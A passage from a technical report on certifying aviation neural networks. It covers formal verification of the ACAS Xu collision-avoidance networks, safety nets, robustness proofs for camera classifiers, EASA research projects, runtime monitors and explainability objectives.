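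## Applying the method to networks with a few physical inputs

Formal methods ought to work best on a small network whose inputs are physical quantities with known limits. The most studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems the FAA is developing to replace TCAS, which large airliners carry today.

### Why networks replaced a table

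The designers of ACAS X model an encounter between two aircraft as a sequence of uncertain steps, and weigh the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculates a score for every possible advisory in every situation and stores it in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers have made the ACAS Xu version about 180 times smaller, but it still exceeds 2 GB, and the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB of memory.

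Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a version with 45 networks that needs less than 3 MB in total. Every network has the same five inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's heading | −π to π radians |
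| ψ | Intruder's heading relative to the drone's | −π to π radians |
| v_own | Drone's speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Two more quantities determine which network to use. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The other is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers reduced to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds.

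Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, which accept any value in a continuous range and could have faults between the tested values.

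### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks ought to have. The third concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the drone:

for every ρ in [1500, 1800], θ in [−0.06, 0.06], ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

In other words, the network always tells the drone to turn. Reluplex, an SMT solver with built-in support for ReLUs, proved this for 42 networks in under eight hours altogether. The times below exclude runs that timed out.

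| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
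| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
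| 10. Intruder far away, different network: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

That makes 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and five timeouts. The best of today's verifiers can settle each of these questions in under two minutes.

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the fault was in the property rather than the networks. In a certification project, the safety team would have to make that decision, since it changes what the system is required to do.

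Rounding error could also make the proofs unsound, which would matter under DO-333. Reluplex calculates in double precision. It checks for accumulated error and repairs it, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### From single advisories to a whole encounter

Ten properties cover very little of what the networks do. Property 3 applies to about one part in 40 million of the input range in the first table. Properties 5 to 10 each concern one network out of 45. Only property 7 covers a network's entire input range, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it.

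Even where a property holds, the drone may not be safe. The proof of property 3 shows that the network gives an alert, but not that it gives one early enough. In this property the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the drone's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time.

To show that the aircraft miss each other, an assessor has to prove a reachability property, which requires a model of how both aircraft move after each advisory. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers had proved such properties by 2019 for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. In a later comparison of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, no method was both complete and able to handle large problems.

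Following an encounter step by step covers only a limited time and lets approximation errors build up. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) avoids both problems by separating the physics from the network. A proof about the equations of motion first establishes which advisories are safe in each situation. A verifier then checks that the network outputs only those advisories. The result holds for an unlimited time, and the verifier never has to simulate the flight. The paper applies this method to the vertical networks for intruders in level flight.

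The same paper shows why good average performance is not enough. One controller did very well in tests but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely winds could make it fail. The researchers found this only through verification.

Collins Aerospace had a similar experience with a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the verifier Marabou showed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which is surely the more dangerous case.

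### Safety nets

For a network that imitates a table, there is a more direct approach than proving properties one at a time. The developer can compare the network with the whole table:

1. List every combination of input values in the table.
2. Run the network on each one and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Wherever they differ, store the table's advisory in a list of corrections.

In flight, the software rounds the inputs to the nearest combination in the table and checks the list for a correction. It runs the network only if it finds none. Christensen and colleagues call this arrangement a safety net. Its output matches the table at every combination in the table, however bad the network is, although a worse network needs a longer list.

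Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for the open-source horizontal and vertical systems, after trying different network sizes and activation functions to find the smallest combination of networks and corrections:

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | 3 | 4 |
| Combinations checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
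| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Training took 77 hours for the horizontal system and 269 for the vertical one. At the speeds measured on an ordinary workstation processor, checking every input combination once would take less than a minute for the horizontal system and about half an hour for the vertical one. The developers trained the networks on the entire table and then tested them on the same data. Reusing training data normally makes a test worthless, but this test includes every input the networks can receive.

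The claimed memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical system. However, the 4 GiB table belongs to a much larger system. The horizontal networks have only three inputs because both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain array with one byte for each combination of input values would give exactly the same advisories in less memory than the safety nets, taking about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one.

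The developers estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Networks might also be more useful at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of speeds and distances for ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion combinations per network, which would need more than a gigabyte even at one byte each. They caution that a safety net for the real system would be considerably larger than theirs.

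### What happens between the listed values

The guarantee applies only to the listed combinations, and the rounding can be coarse. In the horizontal system, directions are 9 degrees apart. For an intruder 5,000 feet away, rounding by half a step, or 4.5 degrees, moves its apparent position about 390 feet sideways. The original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring entries instead of rounding.

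Suppose the developer compares the stopping-distance network with the true distance at every 10 knots from 100 to 180 and finds all nine answers right. In flight, the software rounds the speed to the nearest 10 knots, so at 141 knots it returns the network's answer for 140 knots, 1,400 m. This removes the dip at 141 knots, because the network never receives that speed as an input. But rounding causes errors of up to 50 m, and the estimate jumps by 100 m as the speed passes 145 knots, which breaks the 30 m sensitivity limit.

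An earlier safety net, from 2021, did cover the values in between. Its developers divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used formal verifiers to check that the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box. If the verifiers could not prove this for a box, the developers added it to the corrections. This gives a stronger guarantee, but they applied it only to aircraft with no vertical separation left, each flying at one fixed speed.

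Christensen and colleagues argue that their method meets many of EASA's objectives by construction. The clearest case is LM-04, on generalisation bounds. The applicant can show that the combined system makes no errors on the listed combinations, instead of providing a statistical bound. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 splits this objective into a bound before testing and a check afterwards, and the safety net provides only the check.

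The argument is weaker for LM-12, the stability objective. The comparison shows that the system matches the table, but a small input change that flips the table's advisory also flips the safety net's. The comparison also needs repeating on the flight computer, since rounding could change which advisory is selected when two scores are nearly equal. EASA has not endorsed this reading of its objectives.

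### The bearing-life estimator

EASA has also studied formal methods on an industrial network in ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a project with Collins Aerospace. The network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong answer does not immediately endanger a flight.

Cofer's outline of the project lists three kinds of property: stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as a given input increases. For a bearing, a sensible requirement is that more wear never leads to a longer predicted life. For the stopping-distance network, it would be

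for every v ≤ v′ in D, f(v) ≤ f(v′)

This says that a faster aircraft never needs less runway. The network fails because of the dip at 141 knots.

This property, unlike the sensitivity limit, has no perturbation or tolerance for the developer to choose, so even a step of 1/64 knot into the dip violates it. Neither requirement is enough on its own, since a network that gives the same answer at every speed would pass.

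*Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, a 2024 article, argues that future regulations may require formal verification of monotonicity. That seems plausible, because engineers can often say whether an output should rise or fall as an input increases, even when they can't say what the output should be.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with its intended behaviour, with statistical techniques to check the quality of the data. In Issue 02, these subjects fall under LM-12, LM-13, LM-10 and DM-07. EASA also concluded that the tools needed to scale better, especially for networks with many inputs. The report deliberately does not recommend particular methods or tools.

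The tools have since improved. The competition's queries about the remaining life of aircraft parts are about versions of this network, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these queries in 2026.

The project's effect on EASA's guidance is harder to judge. One of Collins's goals was to propose formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for several key objectives. Issue 02 of the guidance, published 11 months after the project's report, names formal methods for robustness and model conversion but not for stability, although ForMuLA had demonstrated their use for stability too.

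### The cruise-level adviser

Collins has gone further towards certification with a compact network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs a lot of computing time. Collins deliberately chose a simple Level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the goal was to test the certification path rather than to offer a new capability, and that the company worked with the FAA for over a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

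The FAA approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which sets out how Collins can show compliance. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, list the evidence in the company's initial submission as the network's design and domain, its data and training, and its test results. They do not mention a formal proof. This fits Cofer's proposal for Level D, made two years earlier, to treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements, with some additional information about the data and design. The approval is therefore a useful precedent for certifying a network, but apparently not for getting certification credit for a formal proof.

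Collins has a proof method that would suit this kind of function. In a presentation hosted by MathWorks, a maker of engineering software, Collins describes dividing a small, bounded input space into regions and proving that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. If the proof fails for a region, a developer can divide that region further.

For the stopping-distance network, a tool that uses linear relaxation could prove the 50 m accuracy requirement in 80 of the 82 one-knot regions between 99 and 181 knots. Dividing the other two would narrow the fault to speeds between about 140.06 and 141.94 knots. Unlike a safety net, this method covers every speed within a region, so the software does not need to round its inputs.

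### What made these cases tractable

Because every input has a physical meaning, a property such as "an intruder on the left calls for a right turn" makes sense to a pilot and translates directly into limits on the inputs.

For collision avoidance and cruise level, the network can also be compared with the table or algorithm it replaces, which serves as a specification. Cofer points out that machine learning is not strictly necessary for such functions, but it saves memory or computing time. The bearing estimator had no table of right answers for every possible input, so the project had to check more general properties. Comparison with a reference does not reveal errors in the reference itself. If the ACAS X table gives bad advice somewhere, a network that copies it perfectly will do the same.

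The number of inputs matters most for exhaustive comparison. At the speed measured for the horizontal system, checking 1.2 billion combinations would take about seven hours per network, which is still practical. A version of the bearing estimator with 400 inputs would have too many combinations to check, about 10¹²⁰ even if each input could take only two values. A verifier can still prove properties of such a network, because it analyzes whole regions of inputs at once.

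Cofer suggested in 2023 that certification of simple networks could extend to Level A. The applicant would need a full learning assurance process and a justification that the network has no unintended behaviour, based on formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. EASA has initially excluded Levels A and B, even for simple networks, so applicants in Europe cannot yet use these proofs for the functions where they would be most valuable.

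## Applying the method to cameras

Engineers can state limits on the inputs of a collision-avoidance network, but they can't separate pictures that show a runway from those that don't by limiting the value of each pixel. Proofs about camera networks therefore start from particular photographs and cover small changes to each one.

A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 inputs, each with 256 possible shades. Suppose an assessor takes a photograph of an aircraft and proves that a neural network's label for it stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 12 shades. The proof covers up to 10¹⁴³¹ pictures, far more than anyone could test. But if a slight camera movement shifts the scene by one pixel, the new picture is probably not among them, because a pixel where a dark wing meets a bright sky can change by 150 shades.

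Allowing larger changes would not solve this, so movement has to be described separately. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a limit of 0.5 per pixel would let any photograph turn into the same uniform mid-grey. The network would have to label that grey picture "aircraft" because of one photograph and "person" because of another, so it could not pass the check for both photographs.

### Describing a change to a picture

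Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, use three kinds of change. If x′ is the original value of a pixel and x is the new one, they are

noise: x = x′ + n, with a separate n between −ε and ε for each pixel

brightness: x = x′ + b, with the same b for every pixel

contrast: x = μ + c·(x′ − μ), with the same c for every pixel and a fixed average value μ

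A layer added in front of the network encodes brightness or contrast by calculating the changed picture. The photograph is fixed, so the only free input is the brightness value b or the contrast value c, and the verifier has to search a line instead of a space with 1,024 dimensions. The contrast formula multiplies c by the pixel value. Verifiers generally accept only linear operations in this layer, so the pixel values have to be constants, and each photograph needs its own version of the network.

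These formulas can produce pixels brighter than white, which a camera can't do. An assessor could correct this with two more ReLU units per pixel, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) limits any value z to the range 0 to 1.

Fog is close to a combination of the last two changes. A standard formula mixes each pixel with the brightness A of the fog:

x = t·x′ + (1 − t)·A

where t is the share of light that gets through. If everything in the picture is equally far away, this is the same as lowering the contrast to t and then adding (1 − t)·(A − μ) to the brightness. With μ = 0.26, A = 0.8 and t = 0.7, the addition is about 0.16. For a fixed photograph this needs only two free inputs, so it should be practical to verify, although Elboher and colleagues leave combined brightness and contrast to future work. On a real runway the far end is foggier than the near end, and the assessor would need to know how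 far away the scene is at each pixel.

Motion blur is roughly an average of shifted copies of the picture, and an added layer can calculate it from the weight of each copy. Rotation is harder because a point's new value depends on the angle through sines and cosines. When a picture turns by 5 degrees, a point 16 pixels from the centre moves about 1.4 pixels. The assessor can cut the range from −5 to 5 degrees into 100 slices. Within a slice, the point moves less than 0.03 pixels, so its value changes by less than 0.02 even at the edge of the dark wing. The verifier can then treat the change within each slice as a small amount of noise, with a separate limit for each pixel.

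| Change | Free inputs for a 32 × 32 picture | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1,024 | Errors in the sensor | Any movement of the scene |
| Brightness | 1 | Exposure, overall daylight | Shadows, or glare on part of the picture |
| Contrast | 1 | Flat light, thin haze | Haze that thickens with distance |
| Blur | A few | Vibration, poor focus | Objects that move at different speeds |
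| Rotation | 1, in many slices | A tilted camera | Anything new that comes into view at the edges |
| Viewpoint or weather | No agreed formula | Most of what differs between two flights | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |

The changes that are easiest to encode are mostly not the ones that differ between one flight and the next.

### The runway-object study

Elboher and colleagues, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, applied this method to a prototype meant to help pilots notice objects while taxiing. Airbus had recorded video on 400 flights over two years for its autonomous-flight project, ATTOL. The team cropped 224-by-224-pixel pictures, each centred on an object, from the taxiing videos and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. A feed-forward network with about 8,000 ReLU units sorts the pictures into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures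 correctly (85.3%). Airbus does not plan to use this network in a product.

The team used the Marabou verifier, with a limit of 6¼ hours per query and 80 hours per picture for noise and brightness together. They checked only the correctly labelled pictures. The contrast results cover all 1,145 of these, and the noise and brightness results cover the 1,097 that stayed within the 80-hour limit. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's appendix. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

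| Change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.05 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 1.3% | 75.6% | 23.2% |
| Noise up to 0.15 | 0.4% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Contrast up to 10% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Contrast up to 50% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Contrast up to 90% | 21.0% | 78.7% | 0.3% |

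Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce some sensor noise but can't control the light at an airport.

The direction of this result could be known in advance. Making every pixel 0.1 brighter is one of the changes that noise of up to 0.1 allows, so a network that withstands the noise must also withstand the brightness change. The same argument applies to a 10% contrast change, which moves no pixel by more than about 0.074. The study adds the size of the gap, which is very large.

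The noise levels were also severe. A change of 0.05 is nearly 13 shades out of 255, whereas the image classifiers in Kaulen's test had to withstand only 2. A verifier looks for the worst possible pattern of noise, which a real sensor is very unlikely to produce by chance. The counterexamples disprove the property, but they don't show that ordinary sensor noise will often change the label. Random sampling would be a better way to test that.

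Successful brightness proofs took 70 to 84 seconds on average, and every brightness query got an answer. At a noise level of 0.1, successful proofs took about half an hour on average. The number of free inputs probably explains much of the difference in running time.

### Saving nearly 60% of the queries

The team wanted results for five noise levels combined with six brightness levels, or 30 combinations per picture. They avoided running most of these because a larger set of changes is never easier to withstand than a smaller set it contains. If noise of 0.1 alone can change the label, so can noise of 0.1 combined with any brightness shift, and a network that withstands both together also withstands each alone.

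The search starts at the highest noise and the lowest brightness:

1. Run the verifier on the current combination.
2. If it finds a counterexample, mark every higher brightness at that noise level as failed, and move to the next lower noise level.
3. If it finds a proof, mark every lower noise level at that brightness as proved, and move to the next higher brightness.
4. Stop at the edge of the grid.

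Each step removes a row or column, so ten queries are enough for this grid unless some time out. The team ran 13,231 queries, about 12 per picture, and deduced the other 59% of the results. By comparison, a binary search over nine levels needed 3,915 queries and avoided the other 62%.

The method reduces the computation a study needs but does not make a single hard query easier to solve. Verifiers have improved since then, but even the best still have difficulty with some networks that classify 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and a camera for landing an aircraft needs far higher resolution.

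### Finding the runway

A landing system has to locate the runway as well as recognise it. Many detectors draw a box around the object, and engineers score the box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. This score, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not touch. A robustness property can put a lower limit on it:

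for every x in D, IoU(predicted box, correct box) ≥ 0.7

Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 20 high, and a verifier has proved that each edge of the predicted box is within 2 pixels of the right place. The shared area is at least 96 × 16 = 1,536 pixels, and the total area is at most 104 × 24 = 2,496. Dividing the first by the second gives a lower bound of 0.62, which is too low to prove the property. But no single box can produce both figures, because the first requires a box that is too small on every side and the second requires one that is too big. The worst case is the box that is 2 pixels too small on every side, which scores 1,536/2,000, or 0.77, so the property holds.

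*Verification for Object Detection* (2024), by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, bounds the score directly instead of bounding the two areas separately. The method gave better results than the simple calculation in tests on runway pictures from landing approaches and on handwritten digits. Cohen and Ducoffe also worked on the runway-object study.

A fixed IoU limit is a poor safety requirement. When the runway is far away and its box measures 10 by 4 pixels, a predicted box that is one pixel too small on every side scores 0.4. Close to the runway, a box 1,000 pixels wide can be 176 pixels too far to one side and still score 0.7. If that width represents a 45 m runway, the error is about 8 m. The safety team would need to set a limit in metres and work out how many pixels it allows at each distance.

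The design that Durand and colleagues describe would make this easier. Their network locates the four corners of the runway, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from the corners and the camera's calibration. An assessor could then turn a limit in metres into a limit on each corner.

### Proving a property over generated pictures

In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz and colleagues found a way to cover changes of viewpoint. They studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera pictures. They trained a second network, called a generator, to produce a plausible picture from the aircraft's position and heading plus a few random numbers. They then joined the two networks by making the generator's output the controller's input.

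Because the combined network has only a few inputs, most of which have a physical meaning, the researchers could use reachability tools like those used for collision avoidance. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and brings it towards the centre.

The proof holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw a wet runway, the proof doesn't cover wet runways, and the verifier's output wouldn't show this. The researchers therefore measured how well the generator covers the range of plausible pictures. That measurement is statistical, so the overall argument is no stronger than the evidence for the generator. Still, the property is about where the aircraft goes, which matters much more to a safety team than whether a label stays the same when a little noise is added.

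### EASA's research projects

EASA's first work on cameras was with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. Their first joint project, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020, used a landing-guidance system as its example and produced the W-shaped process that EASA later adopted. The second used a system that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on the second project, covers the steps the first had left out, including moving the neural network to the aircraft's computer. It describes checking during operation that the input resembles the data the developers planned for as essential, because performance guarantees depend on this.

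MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a larger project, ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet EASA's learning assurance objectives. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report, carries a notice that it expresses the contractors' opinions and does not bind the agency.

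The team worked on three aviation systems: a detector of dents and lightning damage on aircraft, a system that transcribes air traffic control speech, and ACAS Xu. It also used simpler examples, one of which looks for craters in pictures from the Rosetta space probe. That classifier was more than 95% accurate. According to slides from EASA (2024), the team tried to prove that its answer stays the same when every pixel changes by one or two steps, for 1,312 pictures:

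| Largest change to each pixel | Proved with zonotopes | Proved with polytopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,129 (86%) | 1,212 (92%) |
| 2 | 72 (5%) | 157 (12%) |

Zonotopes and polytopes are geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce, and polytopes were more precise here. In its slides, the team asks whether the sharp fall shows a "limitation of the formal approach or true vulnerability". At least part of the fall comes from the tool, since changing the shape more than doubled the number of proofs at two steps. A search for counterexamples, which the team listed as future work, could show how much of the rest is true vulnerability.

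The damage detector was harder to assess because it did not work well enough to begin with. Its accuracy was 62% on dents and 41% on lightning strikes, for which the team had only 37 pictures, against a target of 95%. Blur and changes in brightness caused a large drop in performance on one type of dent and a smaller drop on another. Accuracy on the second type seems to have been only about 10% before any change, so the smaller drop is not good evidence of robustness.

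One of the more useful results came from a network that classifies heartbeats. Some recordings on which the network was unusually unstable turned out to be mislabeled. The team recommends using stability to find mislabeled training data, which a developer can do without seeking certification credit from an authority.

In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues rate formal methods as suitable for showing that a trained network is stable. For robustness in difficult conditions, they suggest formal methods only in combination with statistical ones. This is almost the reverse of Issue 02 of EASA's guidance, published two months earlier, which names formal methods under robustness (LM-13) but not under stability (LM-12). The project's version makes more sense, because a verifier can handle sensor noise, but nobody has a formula for a snow-covered runway. In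 July 2024 EASA agreed that formal methods are usable for stability, within limits of scale, and planned to use the project's results to improve the evidence it accepts.

### Numalis and the ISO/IEC standard

MLEAP relies heavily on ISO/IEC 24029. The final report takes its descriptions of formal methods from Parts 1 and 2, and refers to Part 2 for examples of disturbances such as blur and noise.

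Numalis edits the 24029 series and helped advise the regulator on methods for meeting its objectives. It also sells Saimple, a tool that carries out one of those methods, using abstract interpretation to measure the robustness of neural networks. The project installed Saimple on its server for the experiments. The final report discloses all three of the company's roles.

The advice may still be right. An ISO editor drafts text that national bodies then vote on, and few people outside such companies have the necessary expertise. But readers should look for independent support where the conclusions favour the product. The final report finds that most of the tools that scale best use abstract interpretation. Results from the verification competition partly support this, since the strongest tools use linear relaxation, a closely related technique, but combine it with branch and bound. The report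 also gives abstract interpretation the highest mark for showing which inputs influenced a decision, but it cites unpublished work by Numalis on the subject, so that rating needs independent confirmation.

### What a local proof says about the next flight

Suppose Airbus had proved that its classifier withstands noise of 0.05 around each of the 1,145 test pictures. On the next flight, the camera photographs a different vehicle in different light. The new picture will almost certainly differ from each test picture by more than 0.05 in at least one of its 1,024 pixels, so none of the proofs would apply to it.

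The proofs would still be useful as statistical evidence. If the network withstands a given change to 98% of the pictures in a representative sample, it probably withstands that change to roughly 98% of new ones. Each result in the sample is certain, but extending the results to the next flight is an estimate that depends on representative data, as with any other test.

The proofs also leave out the pictures that the network got wrong. The Airbus classifier mislabelled 14.7% of its test pictures even without perturbation. For a safety assessment, those errors matter far more than whether a slight change in brightness would alter the other labels. Durand and colleagues similarly object that proofs about pixel noise can represent sensor errors but not changes in the scene.

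Galibert and colleagues reply that a process based on local properties can still be meaningful if the assessor defines the properties well. This is clearly true when the samples can fill the domain. For the stopping-distance network, 41 proofs that each cover one knot on either side would span the whole range from 99 to 181 knots. Sample pictures can't fill their domain, but an assessor can at least spread them across distance, angle, weather and time of day, and report the share proved in each group. A low share would show the developer where to collect more data.

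Durand and colleagues go further and sample only these physical conditions, without proving anything about pixels. In their example, the runway detector is allowed to fail once in 10,000 approaches, and a simulation varies the distance and the angle of descent. An early estimate put the failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the allowed rate. The simulation also showed where the detector failed, so one remedy was to switch it on only within two nautical miles of the runway. They also trained it on all 65 airports that their company's cargo airline served. This reduces the chance of meeting an unfamiliar runway, but the operator has to fly only to those airports.

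### Monitors and other sensors

If guarantees hold only for familiar pictures, the system needs a detector for unfamiliar ones. The detector can miss an unfamiliar picture or reject an ordinary one. If one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of these, one picture in 20,000 will be unfamiliar and get through. If the detector also rejects 1% of ordinary pictures, it will raise a false alarm about every three seconds on a camera running at 30 frames per second.

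Durand and colleagues apply conventional checks to their network's output. The software discards detections with a confidence score below 0.7. It then checks that the four corners form a possible runway, that the runway is the expected one and that the estimated position has not jumped. Finally, it compares the position with those from satellite navigation and the airport's radio landing system.

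Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) developed the geometric check further in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. They adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal. Four corners give eight measurements, but an aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two spare measurements let the software test whether the corners are consistent with each other, given the network's uncertainty about each. If they aren't, the software rejects the result. The check can't catch errors that are consistent with each other, such as when the network finds all four corners of a parallel runway instead. The comparison with satellite navigation might catch that.

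Independent sensors are the best of these replies for landing, because fog that obscures a camera's view has no effect on a satellite signal. They help less with the Airbus classifier, because satellite navigation can't detect a person on the taxiway. Unless the aircraft carries another sensor that can, there is nothing on board to check the camera against.

With the monitors, developers can also return to a kind of proof that authorities already know how to assess. A monitor is ordinary code, like the list of corrections in a safety net, and a developer can write a contract for it. The contract might require every camera position that the software marks as valid to lie within 30 m of the satellite position. A deductive tool could prove this for every possible output of the network, however badly the network was trained, and the proof could earn certification credit under DO-333. The safety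 team would still have to justify the 30 m limit.

This kind of monitor turns some wrong answers into missing ones. That would be a clear gain for the stopping-distance function, because a wrong estimate was hazardous and a missing one only minor. For an aircraft landing by camera with no pilot on board, losing the position estimate close to the ground could be as dangerous as getting a wrong one.

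## Applying the method to explanations

A monitor can reject a camera-based position that disagrees with satellite navigation, but it does not show why the network got the position wrong. An explanation of the network's output might show why. Using explanations in aviation raises two questions. One is whether they can count as certification evidence, and the other is whether an authority can certify a function that displays them to a pilot. These questions are separate because a developer might use explanations to find faults without showing them to users, and a pilot might see explanations that played no part in the network's approval.

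### EASA's objectives for developers and users

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Developers, authorities and accident investigators want to see the model's inner workings, while pilots, controllers and other end users want explanations that suit their current task. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), which describes a decision-support system with an explanation layer, distinguishes three audiences instead of two by separating developers from the people who govern and maintain a system after deployment.

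| Objective | Audience | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01, EXP-02 | Developers, authorities, investigators | List who needs explanations and what for |
| EXP-03 | Same | Choose and document methods that explain the model or its outputs |
| EXP-04 to EXP-07 | Same | Give a level of confidence with each output; monitor inputs, outputs and confidence against set limits |
| EXP-08, EXP-09 | Same | Record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
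| EXP-10 to EXP-12 | End users | Decide which outputs need explaining; make explanations clear, and relevant enough for the user to judge the decision |
| EXP-13, EXP-14 | Same | Set the level of detail; let users adjust it if the system allows customisation |
| EXP-15, EXP-16 | Same | Decide when explanations appear; give more on request |
| EXP-17 | Same | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
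| EXP-18, EXP-19 | Same | Train users to respond to the monitors; warn them of unsafe conditions in time |

EASA expects the developers' objectives to apply at every level of AI, but whether users need explanations depends on what the system does. A display that only shows the stopping distance would probably be Level 1A, where existing flight-deck rules are enough. If the system used the distance to recommend a diversion, it would be Level 1B, and the crew would need explanations to decide whether to follow the advice. A fully autonomous system has no end user to receive explanations, but investigators would still need the recorded data.

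### The relevance property

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers explanations under relevance, which the draft of Part 3 describes as judging whether an output is acceptable by analysing how the inputs influenced it. An engineer might accept the label "runway" if the edge lines had the most influence, but not if a patch of sky did. The draft refers readers to ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, for the techniques.

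The draft also warns against generalising from a few pictures. Each analysis is valid only for its own input, and the next picture may give a very different result. Interpreting each result is also subjective, so generalising amplifies the interpreter's bias.

The draft gives no pass mark for relevance. An assessor could invent one, such as requiring 80% of the influence to fall on the runway, but the percentage would depend on how the chosen technique measures influence.

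### Why a heatmap guarantees nothing

A heatmap colours each input according to its estimated influence on the output. One common technique estimates influence from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Another, LIME, runs the network on inputs near the sample and fits a simple model to the results.

A small experiment on the two-input network from the account of verifiers shows what can go wrong. At the sample input (1, 0.5), the classifier is right because y is 1. The gradient is 2 for x2 and 0 for x1, so a heatmap would highlight x2 and leave x1 dark. Now keep x2 at 0.5 and lower x1:

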